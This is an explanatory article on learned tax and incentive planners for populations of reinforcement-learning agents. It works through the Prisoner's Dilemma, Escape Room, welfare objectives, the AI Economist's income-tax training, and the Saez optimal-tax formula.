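# Learned taxes and incentives for populations of reinforcement-learning agents

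## What a learned incentive designer is and why one is needed

A learned incentive designer is a machine-learning system that changes the rewards other learning systems receive. Those systems, called agents here, each learn to maximize their own reward. The designer adjusts these rewards with taxes, subsidies, bonuses or fines so that the group as a whole does better than it would if left alone. The idea draws on the economics of taxation and on game theory. Researchers have tried it mostly in simulation, in settings ranging from two-player games to a toy economy with trade and income tax.

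### Learners that share a world

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number the programmer defines to measure how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, turns observations into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to a higher return more likely. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for a little less.

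When several such agents share a world, the standard model becomes a Markov game, in which the next state and every agent's reward depend on what all of them do. The easy way to train them is to have each agent treat the others as part of its environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, notes that this is correct only while the other agents keep their policies fixed. If they are learning too, each agent faces a problem that keeps changing. Even when learning converges, nothing directs it toward an outcome that is good for the group, because no agent's objective is the group's total reward.

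The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table uses the payoffs from the experiments in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), and its last column adds a tax, explained below.

| Own move | Other's move | Own reward | Other's reward | Total | Own reward after a tax of 3 on defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
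| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game like this is a social dilemma. Baumann and colleagues use a definition in which mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited, but players must still have some reason to defect. That reason can be greed (4 instead of 3 against a cooperator) or fear (1 instead of 0 against a defector), and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

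### Putting a price on the harm

Defecting lowers the other player's reward by 3, either from 3 to 0 or from 4 to 1, and raises the defector's by 1. The defector's reward includes this gain but not the harm to the other player. Economists call that harm an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on others and that whoever causes it has no reason to count. Pigou wrote in *The Economics of Welfare* that industrialists are interested "not in the social, but only in the private ...". He proposed that the state close the gap between the two with "bounties and taxes", in a passage reprinted in the Conversable Economist's *pigouvian taxes and bounties* (2017).

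A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm. Here the charge is 3 for every defection, which makes cooperating the better move in both cases (3 against 1, and 0 against −2). Any charge above 1 would also do this, but a charge of 3 makes the change in the agent's own payoff equal to the change in the group's total. Switching to defection changes both by 1 − 3 = −2. The designer needs to know only the harm, not the agent's gain. If an agent gained 5 from defecting, the group's total would rise by 2, and the agent would still defect under a charge of 3, as it should.

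Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, carry the concept over to reinforcement learning. They measure an agent's externality as the drop in the group's total expected return when that agent departs from the jointly best action and everyone else sticks to it. In the table this gives 6 − 4 = 2 instead of 3, because the defector's own gain goes into the total. The difference matters if the number is to serve as a tax. Raise the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 5 and the drop in the total shrinks to 1, so a charge of that size leaves defecting worth 4 against 3 for cooperating. The harm to the other player is still 3, and a charge of 3 still works. (Their equation also adds the drop to the agent's reward, where the argument around it needs a subtraction.)

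The harm is seldom constant, though. Garrido-Merchán uses Pigou's example of two roads. One always takes 1 unit of time, and the other takes x, where x is the share of traffic on it. The second road is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it and everyone's trip takes 1 unit. An even split would reduce the average to 0.75. A toll equal to x, the congestion that one more driver causes, brings the second road's time plus toll to 2x. Drivers then spread out until 2x = 1, which is the even split. Better learning would not have closed the gap, because each driver was already minimizing their own travel time.

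### Escape Room and Cleanup

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, introduced a game called Escape Room that shows the same problem in a slightly more structured world. N agents start in a room with a lever and a door. An agent earns 10 for leaving by the door, but the door opens only if M other agents pull the lever, and each of them loses 1. If fewer than M pull it, any agent that moves loses 1. An agent that stays put earns 0. The episode ends when an agent gets out or after five steps.

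At best, M agents pull and the remaining N − M leave, for a total of 10(N − M) − M. The total is 10 − 1 = 9 with two agents and M = 1, and 10 − 2 = 8 with three agents and M = 2.

Ordinary reinforcement learners don't learn to cooperate in the two-player game. Early in training, both players act mostly at random. A player that goes to the lever loses 1, and only the other player can then collect the +10, so training makes lever-pulling rarer. Once the lever is rarely pulled, a player that walks to the door also loses 1 nearly every time. Yang and colleagues trained such agents in 20 independent runs and found that they either stayed at the start or went to the door anyway, with a negative total reward.

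Suppose a player is paid 1.1 for pulling the lever. The puller nets 0.1, which is better than the 0 it gets for staying, and the other player can leave with 10. If the player who leaves funds the payment, it keeps 8.9 and the total is still 9. In the three-player game, it pays two pullers and keeps 7.8, which makes a total of 8 with their 0.1 each. A payment of 0.9 would not work, because the puller would still end up below zero. The 1.1 payment doesn't draw every player to the lever, because once enough others are pulling, leaving through the door is worth far more than 1.1.

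In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Escape Room, by contrast, the best outcome for the group leaves the agent at the lever with −1, worse than if nobody had moved, unless that agent receives a payment or the agents take turns from one episode to the next.

In Cleanup, the other standard test, a designer can't read the size of the incentive needed off the rules. Agents on a small grid earn 1 for each apple they collect. Apples grow on one side of the map, more slowly the more waste there is in a river on the other side, and they stop growing when the waste reaches a certain level. Each episode begins above that level, with no apples. An agent can clear waste by firing a cleaning beam, which earns it nothing. In the version that Yang and colleagues built, it has to stand at the river to do so, and it gives up the apples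 it could have picked in the meantime, while the others are free to pick them. The number of apples it gives up changes with the state of the river and the positions of the agents, which the agents see only as an image.

### The two-level problem

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write the designer's task as one optimization inside another. With the notation slightly simplified:

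$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,W_t-\psi_t\Big]\qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat\theta^{i}=\arg\max_{\theta^{i}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,R^{i}_{\eta}(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

The designer, or planner, picks η, the parameters of its incentive scheme. Agent i picks θ^i, the parameters of its policy, to maximize its own reward R^i_η, which includes what the scheme adds or subtracts when the agents take the joint action **a**_t in state s_t. W_t is the group's welfare at step t, for instance the sum of the agents' rewards before any payments, and ψ_t is what the planner spends on incentives. γ discounts later steps, and H is the length of the episode. The planner scores its scheme by how agents behave after learning under it.

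In two-player Escape Room, η can be a single number, the payment p for pulling the lever. Suppose the planner pays it from outside the game and the agents have learned their best responses. If p is below 1, nobody pulls the lever and the planner scores 0, so comparing p = 0.5 with p = 0.8 shows no difference. Above 1 the planner scores 9 − p, so its score jumps to nearly 8 just past the threshold and then falls as the payment rises. With five players, two of whom must pull the lever, the best total before payments is 28, and Yang and colleagues give the planner's best score as about 26 after subtracting payments.

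Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy, followers observe it, and then they respond. Committing first can raise the leader's payoff considerably. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-by-two game in which the leader gets a payoff of 2 when both sides move at once and 3.5 when it can commit beforehand to a coin flip between its actions. The leader gains this advantage only if the follower can observe the commitment.

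At p = 1, the puller is indifferent. In the "strong" version of the solution, an indifferent follower does what the planner would like, so a payment of 1 is enough. In the "weak" version, the follower does the opposite, so the planner has to pay slightly more than 1. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) solves for the strong version and leaves the weak one to future work. For agents that learn by trial and error, the small extra payment is a sensible precaution, since indifference gives them nothing to learn from.

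Strictly speaking, a tax planner plays a reverse Stackelberg game. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) describes this as a game in which the leader announces a rule that maps the followers' actions to consequences, whereas the leader in the classical game announces a single action. An income tax schedule is such a rule because it sets what anyone will owe at each level of income, rather than a fixed sum for a particular person.

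The formula assumes the agents have finished learning, but in practice they haven't. Training them to the end for every candidate scheme would take too many simulated episodes, so planners usually update while the agents are still adapting. The agents then learn from a reward that changes whenever the planner revises the scheme, and the planner evaluates its scheme on agents still adjusting to an earlier one. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), in which a planner sets income taxes in a simulated economy, describes the result as highly unstable. The effect of a payment is also delayed. If the planner pays 1.1 for the lever in one episode, the agent's behavior in that episode stays the same. The agent pulls the lever more often only after many updates spread over many episodes, long after the episode in which the planner made the payment.

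### Who pays, and why the incentives are learned

A central planner stands outside the game and aims to improve the welfare of the group. It can tax agents as well as reward them, and it needs the authority to do both. Alternatively, agents can reward each other, as in the 2020 work of Yang and colleagues, where each agent learns both how to act and whom to reward. Each agent then gives rewards to increase its own return. In Escape Room the two arrangements lead to the same outcome, because the agent that wants to leave benefits from giving up 1.1 to earn 10. In other games, an agent that rewards whatever benefits itself may well encourage behavior that harms a third agent.

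A simple formula can produce cooperation without any learning, but it can pay out more than necessary. Baumann and colleagues point out that a planner with no limits on what it can hand out can make any such game fully cooperative by paying each agent the sum of all the other agents' rewards. In two-player Escape Room, this gives the puller 10 and takes 1 from the player who leaves, a net outlay of 9, when a payment of 1.1 would achieve the same result.

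Giving every agent the group average needs no extra reward, since it only redistributes what the agents already receive. In Escape Room it would even set the right incentive, because the penalty for pulling the lever is part of what the players share, and both would get 4.5. Effort usually isn't shared. Suppose ten agents can each produce 5 coins through effort that each values at 2 coins, so each gains 3 by working. If the coins are pooled and split equally, an agent's own work returns only half a coin to it for the same effort, so all ten stop working. Yang and colleagues make the same objection in their 2022 paper, citing uniform redistribution of income as a scheme that lowers productivity. Even when the average includes every penalty and all effort, an agent in a large group sees the effect of its own action divided by the number of agents and mixed with the effects of everyone else's,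 which slows learning. Self-interested owners may also refuse to train their agents on the group average.

A well-targeted incentive has to depend on who did what, and when. For the two roads, one can derive it on paper because the cost of congestion is a known function of a single variable. Tax theory handles harder cases, but with less realistic models. Zheng and colleagues note that its typical models cover one-step economies, and that for economies that run over time, concrete results exist only for two steps. In Cleanup, nobody can write down how a payment for cleaning today changes the number of apples two thousand episodes later, after every agent has revised its policy in response. The planner may also not know what the agents value. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* studies this case, in which the planner must estimate the agents' preferences from their responses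 while already steering them.

A learned planner needs none of these formulas. It tries a scheme, observes how the agents' behavior changes, and adjusts the scheme, but it lacks most of the guarantees that a derivation provides. Recent theory recovers a few of them under narrower conditions. For example, *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* proves that its algorithm converges when the agents act independently of one another. Even then, it converges to a stationary point, meaning a scheme that no small change would improve, such as a payment of 0.5 in Escape Room. A much better scheme may exist.

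## Choosing the objective and the kind of incentive

Before learning starts, the designer must choose two parts of the two-level formula: the welfare measure W, and the payments and charges that the planner may set.

The simplest W is the sum of the agents' rewards, which Baumann et al. and Hua et al. both use. It works well enough in small games, where the main question is whether agents cooperate at all. But the sum doesn't reflect how the rewards are divided. In two-player Escape Room, rewards of −1 for the puller and 10 for the player who leaves add up to 9, the same as 4.5 each.

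### Two ways to score an economy

Zheng and colleagues wanted their tax planner to weigh total income against its distribution. Their simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, has 4 or 10 agents that collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill, and working costs labor. An agent that holds C coins and has done L units of labor has the utility

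$$u=\frac{C^{1-\rho}-1}{1-\rho}-L,$$

where ρ > 0 makes each further coin worth less than the one before.

One of their two objectives is a weighted average of these utilities, with weights proportional to 1/C that add up to 1. For four agents with 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, the weights are 0.525, 0.2625, 0.175 and 0.0375, so the richest agent has a fourteenth of the poorest agent's weight. Zheng and colleagues call this objective utilitarian, though others often use that word only for the unweighted sum of utilities.

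If the planner recalculates the weights as incomes change, a rise in one agent's income can lower the score. With logarithmic utility (ρ = 1) and labor ignored, the four incomes give a score of 2.776. If only the richest agent's income changes, rising from 140 to 200, the score falls to 2.761, because the agent with the highest utility now has a smaller weight in the average. Fixing the weights in advance would avoid this.

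Their other objective is equality times productivity. Productivity is the sum of all incomes, and equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

$$\text{eq}=1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini},\qquad \text{gini}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|C_i-C_j|}{2N\sum_i C_i}.$$

Equality is 1 when everyone has the same income and 0 when one agent has everything. The product looks like a compromise between two goals, but multiplying it out gives something simpler. Total income cancels from the Gini term, which leaves

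$$\text{eq}\times\text{prod}=\sum_i C_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<j}|C_i-C_j|.$$

Now rank the incomes from lowest (k = 1) to highest (k = N). The income at rank k enters the sum of gaps with a plus sign k − 1 times, once for each poorer agent, and with a minus sign N − k times, once for each richer one. Its net weight in the whole expression is therefore 1 − (2k − N − 1)/(N − 1), or

$$\text{eq}\times\text{prod}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{2(N-k)}{N-1}\,C_{(k)}.$$

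With four agents, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. For incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 140, the weighted sum is 20 + 26.7 + 20 + 0 = 66.7. Multiplying productivity by equality directly gives the same result, because productivity is 200 and a Gini index of 0.5 gives an equality of 1/3.

So the richest agent's income has no effect on the product. If it rose from 140 to 1,000, productivity would reach 1,060 and the product would still be 66.7. The planner can gain from that agent's work only by taxing its income and redistributing it. Taking a coin from the richest agent and sharing it equally among all four raises the product by 1, while giving that coin to the poorest agent raises it by 2. Each agent's weight depends only on its income rank, so the agent with 20 coins would have the same weight if it had 29.

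The product has no term for labor either. If a poor agent earns one more coin through exhausting work, the score rises as much as if it had received the coin for free. Labor affects this objective only indirectly, because agents weigh it in their own utility when deciding how much to work. In the weighted average of utilities, the same labor lowers the score.

The two objectives can rank the same pair of outcomes differently. Suppose the four incomes above change to 16, 17, 17 and 140. The three poorest agents now have 50 coins between them instead of 60, and the product falls slightly, to 66. The inverse-income average, with utility set equal to income for simplicity, rises from 21.0 to 21.4 because the poorest agent has gained 6 coins.

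Zheng and colleagues saw such a reversal between the two standard tax schedules they compared with their planner. One comes from the Saez formula, which derives optimal rates from the income distribution, the welfare weights and the response of income to tax. The other imitates the 2018 US federal income tax. The Saez schedule always scored higher than the federal one on inverse-income-weighted utility, but the federal schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. This may be partly because they built the same inverse-income weights into the Saez formula. The learned planner, trained separately for each objective, beat both schedules. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result suggestive rather than decisive, partly because the ranking depends on the welfare function.

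A designer who doesn't want to commit to one objective can train a planner for each of many. Rawat describes a climate-policy model called JUSTICE, in which Biswas and colleagues trained one policy for each of a hundred weightings of temperature against economic output. They kept the policies that no other policy beat on both measures. Someone still has to choose one of these, but they can see the trade-off between temperature and output when they do.

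### An income tax, worked through

The planner in the AI Economist sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The marginal rate is the share of the next coin of income that goes in tax. The bracket boundaries are fixed, and the planner picks each rate in steps of five points from 0 to 100%. If bracket j runs from b_j to b_{j+1} and has the rate τ_j, an agent with income z owes

$$T(z)=\sum_j \tau_j\,\min\big(\max(z-b_j,\,0),\;b_{j+1}-b_j\big),$$

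and at the end of each tax year it has

$$z_i-T(z_i)+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}T(z_j).$$

The last term is the rebate. All revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares, so the budget always balances.

The first four brackets in Gather-Trade-Build run from 0 to 9 coins, 9 to 39, 39 to 84, and 84 to 160. If the planner sets rates of 0, 20, 40 and 50%, the agent with 140 coins owes 20% of 30, 40% of 45 and 50% of 56, which is 6 + 18 + 28 = 52 coins.

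| Income | Tax | Rebate | After tax and rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 14.65 | 24.45 |
| 20 | 2.20 | 14.65 | 32.45 |
| 30 | 4.20 | 14.65 | 40.45 |
| 140 | 52.00 | 14.65 | 102.65 |

If nobody works less, equality times productivity rises from 66.7 to 119.1. Raising the lowest rate from 0 to 10% would change nothing here, because each agent would pay 0.90 more and get 0.90 back.

The rebate also lowers the effective tax in a small population. With four agents, the top earner pays 0.50 in tax on its next coin but gets a quarter of that back, so it loses 0.375. With ten agents, it would lose 0.45. Results from four agents therefore reflect a milder tax than the stated rates.

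Zheng and colleagues make the tax anonymous, so what an agent owes depends on its income and never on who it is. Their planner can observe each agent's income and inventory but not its skill. Two agents that each earn 60 coins owe the same tax, even if one built six houses at 10 coins each and the other built two at 30. A fixed charge on skill would raise money without discouraging anyone from building another house, whereas an income tax discourages building because agents can lower their bill by working less.

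### Taxing income or pricing actions

Instead of taxing income, the planner can attach payments or penalties to particular actions, or give each agent rates of its own.

| Instrument | What the planner must observe | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketed income tax with equal rebate | Incomes | Same rules for everyone, balanced budget | Falls on useful and harmful work alike |
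| Payment for an action | Who did it | Agents gain by accepting | Expensive once the action is common |
| Penalty for an action | Who did it | Cheap once the action is rare | Agents may leave if they can |
| Personalized rates | The full state and everyone's actions | Can follow each agent's effect on others | Treats agents unequally and gives them a reason to manipulate their own rate |

An income tax can sometimes resolve a social dilemma on its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, a flat tax of 60% with an equal rebate leaves a lone defector with 2.8, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The cooperator it exploits gets 1.2, more than the 1 it would get by also defecting. Any flat rate above 50% has this effect. In a larger group, though, each agent's share of the rebate shrinks. In Cleanup, agents that stand idle would also get the same rebate as agents that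 clean the river.

Pricing the action is more precise. The simplest version is a fixed rate per unit, which *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) describes as sufficient to steer behavior because it changes an agent's marginal cost. Suppose a household would like to use 10 units of electricity at peak time, and using x units instead causes inconvenience worth (x − 10)². If the planner wants it to use 6, the right charge is 8 per unit, because at 6 units the inconvenience falls at a rate of 8 per additional unit. The planner needs the inconvenience formula to calculate this charge, and usually doesn't know it.

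Whether to reward the good action or penalize the bad one depends largely on how common each is. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a thesis that builds on the 2018 paper, trained a planner whose objective included a small penalty for every reward or punishment it handed out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once the players cooperated with high probability. If a player cooperates 99% of the time, a reward of 1.1 for cooperating averages about 1.09 per round, while a fine of 1.1 for defecting averages 0.011. At the start of training, when players cooperated only 25% of the time, the average reward was smaller than the average fine would have been.

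Hua and colleagues use personalized rates. Their planner observes the whole state and every agent's action, then gives agent i a tax rate θ_i and an allowance rate δ_i. The agent's reward r_i changes by

$$-\theta_i r_i+\delta_i\sum_j\theta_j r_j.$$

With one rate for everybody and δ_i = 1/N, this is a flat tax with an equal rebate. Letting the rates differ makes it much more flexible. In two-player Escape Room, the planner can tax the player who leaves at 20% and give all of the tax to the puller, who ends up with 1 while the other keeps 8. However, the tax rate alone can't penalize an agent for harm it does at a step where it earns no reward, because there is nothing to tax.

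### What each restriction costs

**Budget balance.** Baumann measured the effect of requiring the planner to balance its budget. In one version the planner could add or remove up to 3 units of reward per player, and in the other it could only move reward from one player to the other. He used the Prisoner's Dilemma and two milder dilemmas: Chicken, where players defect only out of greed, and Stag Hunt, where they defect only out of fear that the other player will defect. The table gives the probability that both players cooperate after 4,000 episodes.

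| Game | No planner | Planner can add or remove reward | Planner can only redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 91.4% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 69.2% |

The Stag Hunt results vary widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. The spread would be about this large if seven runs in ten reached almost full cooperation and the other three reached none.

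Baumann's explanation is that in Stag Hunt the best intervention is to make mutual defection worse and mutual cooperation better, and redistribution can't do either. I would put the emphasis on learning, 

because redistribution is enough on paper. A transfer of slightly more than 1 from a lone defector to the cooperator it exploits makes cooperating the better move in all three games. But the transfer matters only in rounds where exactly one player defects, and those become rare once both players mostly defect.

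Other designs relax the restriction. Hua and colleagues penalize their planner for any gap between taxes and allowances over an episode, which discourages deficits but still allows them. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) requires only that the average net budget shrink to zero in the long run, so the planner can run deficits while it is still learning the agents' preferences.

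**A cap on payments.** Baumann's cap of 3 is well above what a planner needs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A planner that rewards cooperation and fines defection at the same time needs only a little over 0.5 for each to make cooperation the better move, whether the other player cooperates or defects.

**What the planner may observe.** Giving the planner poorer information can reduce cooperation more than requiring it to balance its budget. When Baumann's planner had to estimate the value of the players' policies instead of using the exact value, mutual cooperation fell from 98.7% to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 99.0% to 52.2% in Chicken. In Stag Hunt it only fell to 96.0%. The planner also handed out more, an average of 3.31 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of 0.77. However, Zheng and colleagues found in pilot experiments that hiding the map from their tax planner didn't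 affect its performance.

**Equal treatment.** Giving every agent the same rules can lower welfare even when the agents are alike. Rawat reports that Brero and colleagues (2021) proved this for sellers that approach buyers one at a time and quote each a price. Even with one item and two buyers whose valuations come from the same distribution, the best outcome requires different prices.

To see why, suppose two buyers differ only in their place in the queue, and each one's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller should ask the first buyer for 0.5, since the second may value the item more, and let the second have it for free, since nobody comes after. The recipient then values the item at 0.625 on average. The best single price for both buyers, 1/3, achieves an average of 0.593, about 5% less.

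**The right to refuse.** A tax planner normally assumes that no agent can leave the tax scheme. In the worked example above, the top earner drops from 140 coins to 102.65, so it would leave if it could. The remaining three would then share 6.60 coins of revenue, and the poorest agent would end up with 12 coins instead of 24.45. The agent with 30 coins would now lose by staying, so it would leave too, followed by the agent with 20.

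Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, prove a general limit on voluntary incentive schemes. If the budget balances and no agent may end up worse off than before, the planner can only choose outcomes in which the agents' total payoff is at least as high as it was. A voluntary scheme can therefore share out only the gain it creates. The paper's planner first compensates each agent for any loss and then divides what is left. The compensation is a fixed sum, so it doesn't alter what the agent gains or loses by changing its behavior.

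If the objective is the plain sum of payoffs, the right to refuse doesn't worsen the best achievable result in the model, since any increase in the total can leave everyone better off. It can worsen the result considerably if the designer gives some agents priority. In one example, two agents start with payoffs of 0 and −16. With equal weights, the planner can raise the total from −16 to −8, which leaves a gain of 8 to share.

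When the second agent has more than about 71% of the weight, the planner's best permitted target raises that agent's payoff by 7.3 before transfers and lowers the first agent's by the same amount. The second agent must then hand over its entire gain to keep the first from leaving, so both end up with the payoffs they started with. Yan and colleagues call this the agent priority paradox.

Their guarantee applies to the equilibrium the agents eventually reach, so an agent may still lose before then. It also covers only the agents in the model. Yan and colleagues apply their method to markets with a few competing firms. If the total includes only the firms' profits, a scheme that every firm accepts may well raise prices for customers.

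## Training a tax planner alongside the agents it taxes

The AI Economist uses reinforcement learning to train a tax planner and the agents it taxes together. The planner sets tax rates, the agents change how they work and trade, and both update their policies based on the results. Naive joint training fails, but Zheng and colleagues found a training schedule that works. They compared the resulting taxes with those from the Saez formula, a well-known result in optimal tax theory.

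### The Gather-Trade-Build economy

The economy runs on a grid of 25 by 25 cells with four agents, or 40 by 40 with ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain cells, and an agent collects a unit by walking onto it. Building a house uses one unit of each, and the house then stays on the map as an obstacle to the other agents.

Agents can also trade materials. An agent posts an offer to buy or sell one unit of wood or stone for 0 to 10 coins, and the offer stands for 50 steps unless a matching one arrives first. If one agent asks 3 coins for a stone and another then bids 8, they trade at 3, the price of the earlier offer. At each step, an agent chooses from 50 actions: 44 possible offers, four directions to walk in, building, and doing nothing.

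Every action except doing nothing takes labor. In the settings that Zheng and colleagues list, walking one step adds 0.21 to an agent's labor, collecting a unit adds another 0.21, trading adds 0.05 and building a house adds 2.1.

Differences in skill make trade worthwhile. Suppose an agent that earns 10 coins per house has one wood and one stone. It can build and get 10 coins, or it can sell both for 7 coins each and get 14, without the labor of building. An agent that earns 30 coins per house can buy both for 14, build, and keep 16. The trained agents specialized in this way, with low-skill agents gathering and selling materials and the most skilled agent buying them to build houses.

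Skill and the map both encourage this specialization. In Open-Quadrant, the layout Zheng and colleagues analyzed most closely, the least skilled of the four agents starts in a quarter of the map with wood, the next least skilled in one with stone, and the most skilled in one with neither. They attribute the specialization entirely to skill except in their methods section, where they name access to resources as a second cause.

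An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner sets the rates on the first step of each year and collects the tax at the end of the year. The seven brackets start at 0, 9, 39, 84, 160, 204 and 510 coins. The planner picks one of 21 rates for each bracket, which gives about 1.8 billion possible schedules.

### What the two sides observe and how they learn

Each agent observes the 11-by-11 area around it, its own skill and inventory, the market, the current tax rates, and a sorted, anonymous list of last year's incomes. The planner observes every agent's inventory, the market, the tax rates, and each agent's income last year.

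The agents observe the tax rates, so they can learn to respond to many different schedules and adjust as soon as the rates change. This gives the planner some feedback within the same episode. In the Escape Room example, by contrast, a payment for pulling the lever had no effect until the agents had retrained.

All the agents run the same neural network, so each one learns from the experience of the others. They behave differently because the network receives different inputs for each agent, such as its skill and position. The planner has a larger network of its own. Both networks have a memory of earlier steps.

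An agent's reward at each step is the change in its utility since the previous step, and the planner's reward is the change in social welfare. Without discounting, these changes would add up to the final level minus the starting level. But each step's reward counts 0.2% less than the one before, so a gain at the end of the episode counts about 13.5% as much as the same gain at the start. The planner therefore earns more if welfare rises early and stays high than if it rises only at the end.

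Both sides learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard refinement of the policy gradient. The policy gradient moves a network's parameters θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\Big],$$

where π_θ(a_t | o_t) is the probability of action a_t given observation o_t. A_t is the difference between the return that followed the action and the return that a second, learned estimate had predicted. Actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely. PPO also limits how far one round of updates can shift these probabilities, so a few lucky episodes can't overturn the whole policy.

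Each round of training collects 200 steps from each of 30 copies of the economy. The agents' network then gets 40 updates, while the planner's gets 4 at a third of the agents' learning rate. The planner also has far less data to learn from, because 200 steps contain only two tax years. In the four-agent version, a round includes 60 tax decisions and 24,000 actions by the agents.

### Why joint training is unstable

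At the start of training, agents act almost at random, and they can learn to stand still from the labor penalty alone. An agent that walks for half of an episode accumulates 105 units of labor. With the curvature of utility that Zheng and colleagues chose (ρ = 0.23), it needs about 300 coins to offset that labor, or 30 houses at the lowest payout. An agent that hasn't yet learned to build does better by standing still, and then never discovers that building is worthwhile.

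High taxes have the same effect. If the rate is 100% and nobody else earns anything, an agent in a group of four gets back only 2.5 of the 10 coins from its first house. Those coins add 2.63 to its utility, while collecting the materials and building the house subtract 2.52, so a single step of walking leaves the agent worse off than if it hadn't built.

The planner's score depends on how the agents react to taxes, and untrained agents don't react sensibly. Early in training, they may work equally hard at any tax rate because they haven't yet learned to take it into account. Raising taxes then appears to improve equality without reducing production, so the planner learns to set very high rates. The agents eventually respond by working less, and the same tax schedule then scores badly.

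Zheng and colleagues therefore introduce the difficulties one at a time:

1. For 50 million steps the agents learn without any taxes, while the cost of labor rises gradually to its full level. (The settings table in the preprint gives 25 million steps.)
2. Taxes then begin, with a cap of 10% on every rate. The cap rises to 100% over the next 27 million steps.
3. Meanwhile the planner gets a large bonus for choosing rates at random. The bonus shrinks over 50 million steps, and the planner turns to raising welfare. This second phase lasts for 1 billion steps in all.

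The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the planner's policy, the average of −log π over its choices. For each bracket, the entropy ranges from 0, when the planner always picks the same rate, to log 21, or about 3.04, when it picks each of the 21 rates equally often. As long as the bonus outweighs the welfare term, the agents face a wide variety of tax schedules and can learn how much to work under each. The agents get a smaller entropy bonus of their own, so they keep trying new things.

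Welfare falls at first because random taxes are phasing in. It begins to rise after about 30 million steps, when the planner starts to optimize in earnest, but it still swings widely for some time. When Zheng and colleagues withdrew the bonus too quickly, the planner did not improve its score at all. They attribute this partly to badly trained agents distorting the planner's reward.

Rawat describes a similar result in an economy by Curry and colleagues (2022) with 100 workers, 10 firms and a government. The agents learned nothing interesting unless training introduced the consumers, the firms and the government in stages. He notes that theory doesn't explain why staging works. Theory also doesn't guarantee that the AI Economist converges, and Zheng and colleagues don't say which equilibrium joint training should reach. Rawat writes that convergence in this literature just means that training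 has stopped changing the policy. A different starting point could lead to a different tax schedule. Rawat finds no test of this in the papers that use staged training, although repeated runs of the AI Economist with different random seeds end up with similar taxes.

### The Saez formula and the elasticity gap

The planner's main competitor is a formula that Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate at each income z:

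$$T'(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

- G(z) is the average welfare weight of agents that earn more than z, on a scale where the average over everybody is 1. If G = 0.4, an extra coin for these agents counts 0.4 times as much as a coin shared equally among all.
- a(z) describes the shape of the income distribution. It equals z f(z)/(1 − F(z)), where f is the density of incomes at z and 1 − F(z) is the share of agents that earn more. It is large when many agents earn about z and few earn more.
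- e(z) is the elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when the share of the next coin that the earner keeps rises by 1%.

The formula comes from balancing two effects. Suppose the planner raises the marginal rate by a small amount dτ, but only on a narrow band of incomes from z to z + dz. Every agent above the band pays dτ dz more. Each coin of this costs 0.4 in welfare (if G = 0.4) and yields 1 when the planner shares it out, so the gain is (1 − G)(1 − F) dτ dz. The agents inside the band, a share f dz of the population, now keep less of their next coin. Each earns e z dτ/(1 − τ) less, and the planner loses the fraction τ of that in revenue. At the best rate the gain equals the loss:

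$$(1-G)(1-F)=\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,e\,z f.$$

Dividing by 1 − F and solving for τ gives the formula.

The rate depends heavily on the elasticity, e. With illustrative values of G = 0.4 and a = 1.5, the rate is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.305), or 31.5%, when e = 0.87, and 0.6/(0.6 + 4.5), or 11.8%, when e = 3.

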